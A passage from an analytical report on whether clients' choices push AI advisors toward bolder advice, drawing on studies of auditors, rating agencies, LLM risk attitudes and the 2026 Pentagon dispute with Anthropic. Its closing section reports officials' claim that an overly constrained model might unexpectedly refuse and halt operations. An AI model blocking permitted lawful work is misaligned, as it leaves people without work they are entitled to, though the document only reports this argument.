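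Clients can tell advisors apart fastest when decisions are small and frequent. An online shop that reprices thousands of products a day can give two models 1,560 decisions each in a morning. Market selection on results should therefore work quickly for pricing, advertising and stock control, and hardly at all for mergers or wars. A model's success at setting prices is little reason to trust it with a merger.

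### Harm that arrives after the record closes

None of these methods helps with costs that fall far in the future. The mining company's cheap waste pond saves $10 million in the first year's accounts. By the time it leaks, the model that recommended it will have been out of service for almost three decades, and the directors who approved it will have retired.

Executives judge results over much shorter periods than that. In a survey for the consultancy McKinsey and Canada's national pension investor, published by FCLTGlobal, 79 per cent of executives and board members felt the most pressure to deliver financial results within two years or less. On a two-year record, an advisor that recommends the pond looks $10 million better than one that recommends proper disposal. It would look just as good if the company itself were certain to pay the full $30 million for the damage later.

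More data makes this worse. Two years of results from a million clients include no thirty-year outcomes, but they do provide strong evidence that clients who put off their costs do better, with no extra spread in their results to arouse suspicion. An advisor that gambles recklessly eventually ruins some clients, and a careful observer can count them. But if an advisor shifts costs into the future, all its clients are satisfied for as long as anyone is measuring, so clients will choose it more reliably as they get better at measuring results.

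## How clients choose an advisor before they see results

A client who has seen only a few outcomes must still choose an advisor. Before any results arrive, the client can see how sure each advisor sounds and whether each one recommends what the client already wanted to do.

### Confidence sells

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran three experiments in which advisors tried to sell their advice. In the first, advisors competed for customers. In the second, each advisor was paired with a customer and had no rivals. Advisors were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they exaggerated more when they had competitors. In the third experiment, some advisors were better than others, and competition still made them overconfident.

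Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* quotes a New Scientist account of an experiment in which volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each advisor was. Buyers preferred confident advisors, even those with poor track records. Don Moore argued that competition can therefore push advisors to claim more and more certainty.

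Buyers are less forgiving when they see an advisor's errors. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) used the same weight-guessing task but assigned each person a single fictional advisor. Confident advisors claimed to be about 95 per cent sure on average, and unconfident ones about 30 per cent. Half of each kind were right about the first five photographs, and half were wrong every time. When 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those guesses, they rated confident advisors who were wrong least credible, at 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for unconfident advisors who were equally wrong and 4.00 for confident advisors who were right.

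A second study, with 377 participants, varied how easily people could check their advisor. The table shows how far people moved from their first guess toward the advisor's answer after hearing the advice, as an average share of the distance between the two.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| Available for a fee | 77% | 54% |

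The gap in the top row is small enough to be due to chance. With free feedback, accuracy mattered much more, and people moved 82 per cent of the way towards accurate advisors and 53 per cent towards inaccurate ones. Without feedback, they could not tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, so they relied on confidence.

The bottom row is probably the closest to strategic advice, since a client can usually pay to find out more about an advisor. Feedback cost one lottery ticket, when a perfect guess earned only two, and people bought it 22 per cent of the time. They bought it less often for confident advisors (0.63 times out of five) than for unconfident ones (1.58 times), so an overconfident advisor can avoid the checks that would expose it.

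Overconfidence can lead to aggressive advice. Suppose a takeover would earn a company $100 million if it worked and lose $150 million if it failed. The company should go ahead only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the true chance is 55 per cent, a well-calibrated advisor would advise against the takeover, but an overconfident one that put the chance at 80 per cent would recommend it. An advisor could be just as overconfident about failure and talk its client out of good deals. But advisors often recommend waiting because they don't know enough yet, and that is hard to say with great certainty. A market that rewards confidence may therefore penalise restraint about risk, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

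### Agreeable advice

In a recent experiment, people showed no preference for advisors who told them what they expected to hear. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) asked 307 people to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, six or seven of them green and the rest blue. Each person had one or two computerised advisors, and each advisor was equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss. The first piece of advice was free, and people paid a small fee for the next.

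A sensible buyer would trust an advisor more if it said "green" than if it said "blue". With seven green balls and one advisor, the chance that the advisor is perfect is 58 per cent after it says "green" and 38 per cent after it says "blue". After "blue", its next piece of advice isn't worth buying. But people bought advice about as often after either answer. Many repeated what they had done in the previous round if their guess had been right, even though every round brought new advisors.

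Bregolin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice more highly if it matched their own view of the best investment strategy. Agreement may help to sell advice mainly when clients care about the answer, as they are unlikely to when the question is the colour of a ball. In some markets, clients care a great deal and can easily leave an advisor who disagrees with them.

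### Garages that fail cars

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and sets the fee, so garages can't compete on price. They can compete by passing cars that ought to fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A garage that loses a customer loses a test fee of only $11 or about $27, depending on the area, but it may also lose servicing and repair work, which for one fairly ordinary Jeep could come to more than $2,200 a year.

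Each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher, after adjusting for differences in the cars and neighbourhoods. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, that is roughly one in every 80 failures becoming a pass. The first rival seems to have made about three times as much difference.

Several comparisons suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. Competition made garages more lenient only with cars from before the 2001 model year, which had looser test rules that made cheating easier. It also had no effect on leniency for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

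New garages reacted most strongly to competition. With no rival nearby, the pass rate at a garage in its first year was almost one percentage point lower than at an established garage. But it rose about four times as fast with each added rival, so on these estimates new garages are more lenient only when they have at least five rivals close by, compared with an average of 1.6. New firms therefore do not always start a decline in standards, though they may lead one in crowded markets.

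Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, or about one test in 700. They caution that the number of nearby rivals isn't random, so they can't prove from the data that competition caused the leniency.

### Auditors and pay consultants

A company's auditor can damage it with an unfavourable opinion, such as doubt that the company will survive another year. Early American studies concluded that sacking the auditor didn't help, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no better than the old auditors' last ones. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used British data to challenge that reasoning, because the right comparison is between what the new auditor would say and what the old one would have said in the same year.

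Suppose a company received a clean opinion last year but its finances have since collapsed. Its old auditor has a 60 per cent chance of issuing a bad opinion, and a new one has a 40 per cent chance. Switching improves the company's odds, even if the new auditor issues a bad opinion and the company's record looks worse than it did before the switch.

For each British company, Lennox estimated the chance of a bad opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched. The difference helped to predict which companies changed auditors. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998, covering 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals. Opinion shopping appeared to motivate 142 of the dismissals, or 17 per cent. In those cases, switching cut the estimated chance of a bad opinion by 18 percentage points on average. In the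 other dismissals, it raised the chance by nearly 2 points, which helps to explain why earlier researchers had found no benefit overall.

These motives are inferred from a statistical model, and they account for fewer than 1 per cent of the decisions in the sample. Only about 7 per cent of opinions were unfavourable, so most companies had no bad opinion to avoid. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies obtained better opinions by changing audit firms, but found no sign that they did so by changing the partner in charge.

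Pay consultants are a closer parallel to AI advisors because they recommend what a company should pay its executives but cannot approve it. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* covers companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms, from 2002 to 2008. Executives got bigger salary rises in the year their company switched its main consultant. Their pay also became less risky, with more of it in bonuses and less in shares. Companies that only added consultants did not give bigger rises. Some companies may have decided on a rise first and then looked for a consultant to support it, which would also be shopping for an opinion.

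### A third rating agency

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, growing faster in some industries than in others.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to show that the two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after closer controls for each company's finances.

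Ratings also became less informative. When Fitch's market share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share on ratings, so the finding needs to be treated with some care.

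Becker and Milbourn concluded that the inflation they found arose because competition had probably reduced the future profits that made a reputation for accuracy worth protecting. Issuers shopping for better ratings can't explain it. The two older agencies rated essentially every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer could not escape a bad rating by going to Fitch. Advisors can therefore become more agreeable as competition grows, even if hardly any clients leave.

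### Taxpayers who want a careful preparer

Tax advice may not follow the same pattern. Clients choose their advisors, and aggressive advice saves them money, but many don't want it. "Aggressive" here mostly means taking more risk of a penalty, though it also shifts costs onto other taxpayers. Hite and McGill found in 1992 that many American taxpayers preferred cautious preparers, and Sakurai and Braithwaite found much the same in Australia in 2003.

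People may tell researchers that they want an honest tax preparer and then hire someone else. Evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Battaglini and colleagues studied Italian taxpayers and found that clients tend to end up with accountants who share their tolerance for evasion, whether high or low.

Nearly all drivers who take a car for an emissions test want it to pass, because a lenient test does them no harm and the pollution mostly affects other people. Taxpayers differ over whether the saving from an aggressive preparer is worth the risk, because they may have to pay the penalty themselves.

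### Sorting and drift

When clients differ in what they want, switching can sort them among advisors without making advice more aggressive overall. Suppose 30 out of 100 clients want an aggressive advisor and 70 want a cautious one, but a coin toss decides which kind each client starts with. About 50 start with an aggressive advisor, and 30 have one after every mismatched client has switched. If ten had started with an aggressive advisor, the number would rise to 30 and then stop.

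With drift, by contrast, clients keep switching to aggressive advisors. If one in ten of the remaining cautious clients switches each year, the 70 cautious clients fall to about 24 after a decade. Evidence that some clients leave advisors who urge restraint doesn't by itself distinguish drift from sorting. That also requires counting the clients who leave aggressive advisors and checking whether the switching stops.

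Sorting can still do harm. Suppose clients and advisors each have a taste for aggression of either 0 or 2, in equal numbers, and a client acts on the average of its own taste and its advisor's. Suppose also that harm to outsiders grows with the square of how aggressively the client acts. If clients and advisors pair up at random, a quarter of clients act at 0, half at 1 and a quarter at 2, for an average harm of

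$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 4=1.5.$$

After sorting, half the clients act at 0 and half at 2. Advice is no more aggressive on average than before, but average harm rises to 2 because the most aggressive clients no longer have advisors who hold them back.

The kind of aggression probably determines which of the two happens to AI advice. Taking more risk or pressing rivals harder can badly hurt the client, so clients are likely to differ over it, as taxpayers do. Shifting harm onto third parties or into the future is more like the emissions test. Every mining company saves money with the cheap waste pond, so most have little reason to prefer an advisor who objects to it. Drift is therefore most likely where the advice harms outsiders but not the client.

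When clients compete with each other, a market in which they choose advisors who suit them can also shift towards aggressive advice over time. One taxpayer's dubious deduction doesn't shrink a neighbour's refund, so a cautious taxpayer can keep a cautious preparer indefinitely. But an airline that cuts its fares takes passengers from its competitors, and a cautious competitor that loses enough of them may change its advisor or go out of business. The tax evidence is reassuring about what clients want, but it comes from a setting in which aggressive clients put little direct pressure on cautious ones.

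### Permission and advice

Most of these markets differ from strategic advice because a garage, an auditor or a rating agency gives its client something that other people accept. A false pass lets a driver keep using a dirty car for another year, and an undeserved rating lowers a company's borrowing costs for as long as investors believe it. A strategic advisor only makes recommendations, so if an AI advisor wrongly approves a takeover, the takeover still loses money. A client that wants good results therefore gains nothing by looking for an advisor that will approve its plan. The findings on inspections and ratings probably overstate the pressure on ordinary strategic advisors to approve what clients want.

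But clients may also want backing for a decision they have already made. A chief executive who has settled on a takeover still has to persuade the board, and a favourable report from a respected AI model could help. The pay consultants' recommendations similarly gave boards a reason to approve what executives wanted. Clients are most likely to shop around for an AI advisor that agrees with them when they plan to use its answer to convince others or to deflect blame later.

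Shopping among AI models is also much easier than changing auditors, because a manager can put the same question to several models, or reword it, in a few minutes. If each model has a 10 per cent chance of approving a bad plan and their errors are independent, a manager who asks five has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one yes, and one who asks ten has a 65 per cent chance. These chances are lower if the models tend to make the same mistakes. American listed companies have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the former one, but a manager could easily discard four unwelcome answers from AI models without leaving a trace outside the company.

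A board could insist on seeing every answer, or ask a model directly. Many companies already have board members do a similar job on an audit committee, which oversees the company's auditors. Lennox found that these committees approved 38 per cent of the auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping and 65 per cent of the others. The committees seem to have recognised the practice fairly often, but every auditor in that comparison was dismissed anyway. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that had objected.

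## What buyers of general-purpose AI select on

Companies buy a general-purpose AI model for many uses, unlike drivers who take a car for an emissions test and want little besides a pass. They want the model to write software, answer customers and summarise contracts, and perhaps occasionally to say whether a takeover is a good idea. How much the market rewards bold advice depends on how much that last use counts when companies pick a vendor.

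### What companies say they want

Bold advice isn't among the leading answers in two surveys of how organisations choose AI vendors and why they switch models. Most published surveys come from firms with something to sell. When the analyst firm Futurum asked organisations how they choose AI vendors, technical expertise came first, followed by data handling and privacy (51 per cent) and price (45 per cent). Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, asked companies in 2024 why they had moved to a new model. Willison (2024) quotes the most common answers: security and safety (46 per cent), price (44), performance (42) and expanded capabilities (41).

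Boldness may still affect sales. A client who made more money by following bolder advice would probably give "performance" as the reason for switching. Surveys also miss reasons that people don't recognise or won't admit.

Still, bolder advice probably has little effect on a vendor's sales. Suppose 1,000 companies choose between two models that are identical except that one gives bolder advice. Thirty of the companies care about strategic advice, and 20 of those prefer the bold model. The other 970 split evenly, so the bold model ends up with 505 customers, five more than half. If its vendor then raised the price and one in twenty of the customers who don't care about strategic advice left, it would lose about 24 customers, more than the five it gained from bolder advice.

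Many companies also buy from more than one vendor. Harris Poll surveyed 600 chief information officers for Dataiku, which sells software for working with several models, and 81 per cent expected to rely on at least two providers in 2026. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies where around 85 per cent used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic, so at least about 40 per cent must have used both. Companies often divide work among vendors by task. According to Slator's *Crowdin Survey Enterprise AI Use*, 47.4 per cent of 152 business users of AI translation had several providers and sent different languages to different models.

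A company that has contracts with two AI vendors can send its strategy questions to whichever model gives the answers it prefers. That is a form of market selection, but it would hardly show up in the vendors' market shares.

### Which model is the bold one?

Buyers who wanted a bold advisor would first have to find out which model that was. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and made them answer with a single letter. They then estimated how heavily each model weighs risk by fitting its choices to

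$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a higher $\beta$ means more caution.

All twelve models were risk-averse, but $\beta$ ranged from 0.0031 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3. On these estimates, the Qwen model would switch from a portfolio that returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 to one with a standard deviation of 30 if the second returned about 7.6 per cent. Ministral would switch at about 17.2 per cent.

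A model's attitude to risk can also carry over from one kind of decision to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. In each task, they compared how dangerous each model or person thought the situation was with how boldly that model or person acted. This separates willingness to take risks from failure to notice them. Five models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models' risk attitudes also covered a narrower range than the people's.

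Buyers who compare models' willingness to take risks will find that the rankings differ from study to study. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) used questionnaires and found OpenAI's GPT moderately aggressive and Meta's Llama more conservative. But Buchanan and Foster estimated that GPT-4o was the most cautious of five commercial models. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested twelve models and found that a version of Llama was by far the most willing to take risks.

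Studies disagree about the general level of caution too. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues) describes most of the models it tested as risk-neutral, while *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found two models more risk-averse than the people surveyed. Differences in tests and model versions probably explain much of the disagreement. A buyer would have trouble identifying the vendor with the boldest model, and the vendor might have replaced that model by the time the buyer found it.

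Earlier work suggests that training a model to behave ethically can make it more cautious. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) took Mistral 7B, a small open model, and trained it further to be harmless, helpful and honest. Most of the model's answers about its own attitude to risk were neutral before this training, and 98 per cent were risk-averse afterwards. Both versions also read company earnings calls and scored how much each company would invest. The average score fell from 0.124 before the training to 0.001 after it. Telling the model to embrace risk did not easily undo the change. A later version of the work, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), covered 50 models and estimated that a 10 per cent increase in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent.

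If training a model not to harm people also makes it timid about money, customers who reject timid financial advice may end up with models that are less careful about harming people. But recent tests suggest that customers can usually get bolder advice from a well-behaved model by asking for it, in which case they have no reason to choose a less careful one.

### Changing the instruction instead of the vendor

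A client can configure a model by writing a standing instruction that the model receives before every question. The client might explain, for example, that the company is a small challenger and can survive losing a bet. Writing the instruction takes a minute and requires no new contract.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) measured the effect on small open models with a 13-question test that financial planners use. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

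| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training to follow instructions | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

With a neutral prompt, the four scores are within about 5 points of one another. An aggressive prompt raises the last model's score by 22 points. Nearly every commercial model has been trained to follow instructions. This training also widened the gap between a model's aggressive and cautious scores, from about 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen.

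Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave the twelve models seven instructions ranging from extremely risk-seeking to extremely risk-averse. The correlation between the requested and measured risk attitudes was at least 0.90 for eleven of the models and 0.41 for the other, a small Qwen reasoning model. A model with a high correlation moves in the right direction but may still move too far or not far enough.

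The clearest evidence on recent commercial models comes from *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which asked seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, how much of their savings 100 American households should put in shares. It asked about each household eleven times, changing only the household's stated willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10. The recommended percentage in shares rose by 48 to 72 points from 0 to 10, depending on the model, and by about 11 to 16 points from 5 to 7. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash advised every household to hold no shares, whatever its age or wealth.

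Human advisors seem less pliable than AI models. Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and others in which a model's advice responded to the client's declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advice did. A company that wants bolder advice may have to replace a human consultant, but it can get that advice from an AI advisor by editing a sentence in its instructions.

Clients can also change the advice without meaning to. In an American survey that asked the same people the same question about risk two years apart, 41 per cent of households gave a different answer the second time. When Bakshi and colleagues gave models both answers and kept everything else the same, the advice for those households moved by 24 to 35 points on average. Likewise, a chief executive might get bolder advice when describing the company's position after a good quarter than after a bad one.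 In a scripted test, a clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected the answer.

A client with access to a model's weights can not only instruct it but retrain it. Buchanan and Foster retrained a small Llama model to have a risk-aversion parameter of 0.0045, and measured 0.00456 on portfolios that were not in its training data. They also trained a version to be almost indifferent to risk. Retraining takes more skill than writing an instruction, though, and companies that use a commercial model usually can't retrain it so freely.

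### Faster changes in advice, smaller changes in market share

Buyers' ability to configure a model weakens the argument that the market will favour vendors with bolder models, but strengthens the argument that demand will make advice bolder. Suppose 200 of a vendor's 1,000 clients want bolder advice. If they could get it only from a rival vendor, and one in ten was willing to move each year, 20 would have it after a year. If they could get it by writing an instruction, all 200 could have it within a week. The vendor would lose no clients, so market shares would not show the change, and the vendor would have little commercial reason to retrain the model.

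Instructions are also easy to copy. If a company does well and its staff describe their prompt, competitors can adopt it the same day. In the laboratory markets where players copied the top earner, they changed output one round at a time, and a widely shared prompt could spread at least as quickly. Software firms that build strategy tools on someone else's model can change the advice for all their customers at once.

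Being able to configure an AI advisor does not in itself favour bold advice, because a cautious client can ask for caution just as easily. If clients differ only in taste, configuration lets them get the advice they prefer sooner, after which they have no reason to keep changing it. Configuration speeds up a continuing drift towards aggressive advice only if something else keeps pushing clients that way, such as losing contests to bolder rivals. It also makes mistakes easier to reverse, if the client notices them.

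The tests above mostly concern financial risk, so they don't show how far an instruction can change advice about putting pressure on a competitor or leaving waste for the next generation. Developers' training probably sets some limits, since Claude Opus 5.5 refused every cartel in the vending-machine games. A client who wants help with a cartel may therefore have to change vendor, use an open model, or press the developer to lift the restriction, as the Pentagon has done over military uses. Vendors probably face the most pressure over conduct that their models won't help with however they are prompted, and much of that conduct harms people other than the client.

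### Four hundred pensions

Bolder advice matters only if clients act on it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55, all of whom bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions. In spring 2024 the participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choices. A simulation of their retirement wealth determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won, so both risk and return affected what they earned.

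Each person saw one of two recommendations, assigned at random. The aggressive one, from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, put 30 per cent of the money in one very risky product and 20 per cent in another risky one. The conservative one, from GPT-4o, put 40 per cent in the two safest products. Both models received the same information and the same prompt. A client who never writes an instruction may therefore get quite different advice just because the vendor releases a new version.

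Choi and colleagues wanted to know the pass-through, which is the share of the difference between two recommendations that shows up in what clients do. They treated each portfolio as a list of eleven percentages and located it on the line between the conservative recommendation $r^C$ and the aggressive one $r^A$:

$$a(p) = \frac{(r^A - r^C)\cdot(p - r^C)}{\lVert r^A - r^C\rVert^2}.$$

On this scale, the conservative portfolio is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. Adjusted for starting positions, the two groups' average final positions were 0.37 apart (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), so about 37 per cent of the difference in advice was reflected in the final portfolios.

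After seeing the AI's recommendation, 81 per cent of people revised their portfolios, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half of the suggested change. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. Before revising, 27 per cent believed their portfolio offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but only 3 per cent had one that did.

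People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with higher expected returns and more risk, but no detectable improvement in the Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of return relative to risk, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the volatility. The null result is unsurprising, since the two recommendations differed by only 0.072 on this measure, and with 37 per cent pass-through the experiment would have had to detect a gap of less than 0.03. The conservative portfolio has the better ratio if we assume the products' returns are uncorrelated, but the aggressive one does if we assume a modest correlation of 0.2.

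The participants did not choose their advisor and could not dismiss it, so the experiment measures how advisors influence people, not which advisors people select. Its results can still help estimate the effect of selection. If the share of clients with an aggressive advisor rose from 50 to 70 per cent, average advice would move a fifth of the way from the conservative recommendation to the aggressive one. If 37 per cent of that change passed through to clients' behaviour, their behaviour would move by about 7 per cent of the distance between the two recommendations.

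The true figure could be higher for companies, because a client who asked for bold advice is probably more willing to follow it than someone who received it by chance. The effect might also build with repeated advice. The experiment had only one round, but if each round closed 37 per cent of the remaining gap, three would close 75 per cent. But the figure could instead be lower, because a company's board can reject a plan outright, whereas someone dividing up a pension can easily move part of the way towards the advisor's recommendation.

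### What leading models advise by default

Restraint can also mean slowing a decision down or bringing in more people. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) is an exploratory note that compares how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered in four invented cases with the answers its author hoped for.

In the first case, the head of a leading AI company says that the safety team can't rule out that the newest model is deceptive and wants to pause development. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and aren't pausing. The author hoped the models would question the rumour and suggest options between pausing and carrying on, such as a 90-day pause or contacting the other companies directly. They might also have asked what evidence would make the user stop, and whether one person should decide this alone. Instead, they mostly analysed the strategic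 situation in detail, a response the author called "fairly bad".

The other cases were less dramatic. A senator's aide asked which health bills to prioritise, and a couple of the models mentioned the public benefit of a pandemic-preparedness bill, though only in passing. An OpenAI executive needed to divide computing power among teams, and the models gave opinions too readily, without asking about the process. They did reasonably well with a product manager who wanted to change careers.

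The note reflects a couple of days' work and one person's judgement, and it describes its conclusions as very tentative. But all three products had much the same weakness, so a leader who wanted an advisor that slows things down could not have got one just by switching among them. The note also warns that models which challenge users too often will seem annoying or preachy. Restrained advisors could therefore sell less well, even when their restraint never makes a client lose a contest.

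Vendors differ in some kinds of caution. INSEAD Knowledge's *How your choice of AI shapes your decisions* describes four advisory styles. ChatGPT tended to present formally reporting a problem as routine, while Gemini moved quickly towards formal safety procedures and institutional intervention when the risks in healthcare or aviation were high. A hospital might reasonably choose between them on that basis, though this kind of difference is not among the leading answers that Futurum and Menlo report.

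### An experiment that a vendor could run

Evidence is missing on whether clients keep a bolder advisor when everything else is the same. A vendor could test this by giving consenting business customers the same model at the same price, with a hidden instruction that makes the advice bolder for a randomly chosen half. The vendor would then record who renews, how much each customer spends, how many strategy questions they send and whether they write their own instructions to reverse the change. Separate groups could receive advice to take more risk, to press rivals harder or to shift more cost onto outsiders, since customers may welcome one of these and reject another.

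If 80 per cent of customers renew with ordinary advice and 85 per cent with bolder advice, a vendor would need about 900 customers in each group to detect the difference at the usual statistical standards. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 6,000 in each group. Outside researchers would struggle to recruit that many companies, but a large vendor could.

In a second stage, customers could try both versions and choose one before seeing any results, then choose again a year later. The first choice would show which kind of advice they preferred, and any change in the second would show how much they had learned from the results. Comparing customers in winner-takes-all markets with ordinary businesses would test whether that kind of competition drives the choice. A less expensive study could ask executives to choose between imaginary advisors that differ in price, accuracy and boldness,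 but people who say they want a cautious advisor may still renew the bold one. Vendors already test model changes on samples of users, so some may have part of the answer in their records.

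## Governments as buyers of AI advice

A government can do more to a vendor it dislikes than stop buying from it. In 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the company would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. This is the clearest case of a state dropping an AI vendor over the vendor's restraint, though the dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, not what Claude advised.

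### The Pentagon drops Claude

Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts*. By then, its usage policy had banned domestic surveillance and weapons work for more than a year. The military ran Claude inside Maven, an intelligence system built by Palantir. Claude summarised information and couldn't fire weapons, as Scientific American explained, but its advice still had serious consequences. Maven was supplying and ranking targets for the American campaign in Iran, according to press reports collected in McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

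In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February, according to the court's chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

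The Pentagon said it had no intention of using AI in either of the ways Anthropic bans, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), but it objected to having to ask. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said there was a lot of grey area around the two bans, and that it was unworkable to negotiate each use with a vendor or to have Claude unexpectedly block one.

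On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, barred military contractors from doing any business with it, and allowed six months for a handover, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified network the same evening.

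Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts disagreed. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation, though Semafor noted that the Pentagon could still buy from other vendors. Lin made the block permanent on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no proper chance to respond, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. She also ruled against eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, that had stopped using Anthropic's products.

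On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

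On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

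### Seven months to switch

The Pentagon moved to replace Claude without waiting for the courts. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing Claude in the Iran operations. The Marine Corps moved faster, and by 20 March a colonel had told Janes that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

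By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times (*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that month that the switch was about two-thirds complete. On 31 August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). On 10 September Michael said the switch was about 90 per cent complete for classified systems.

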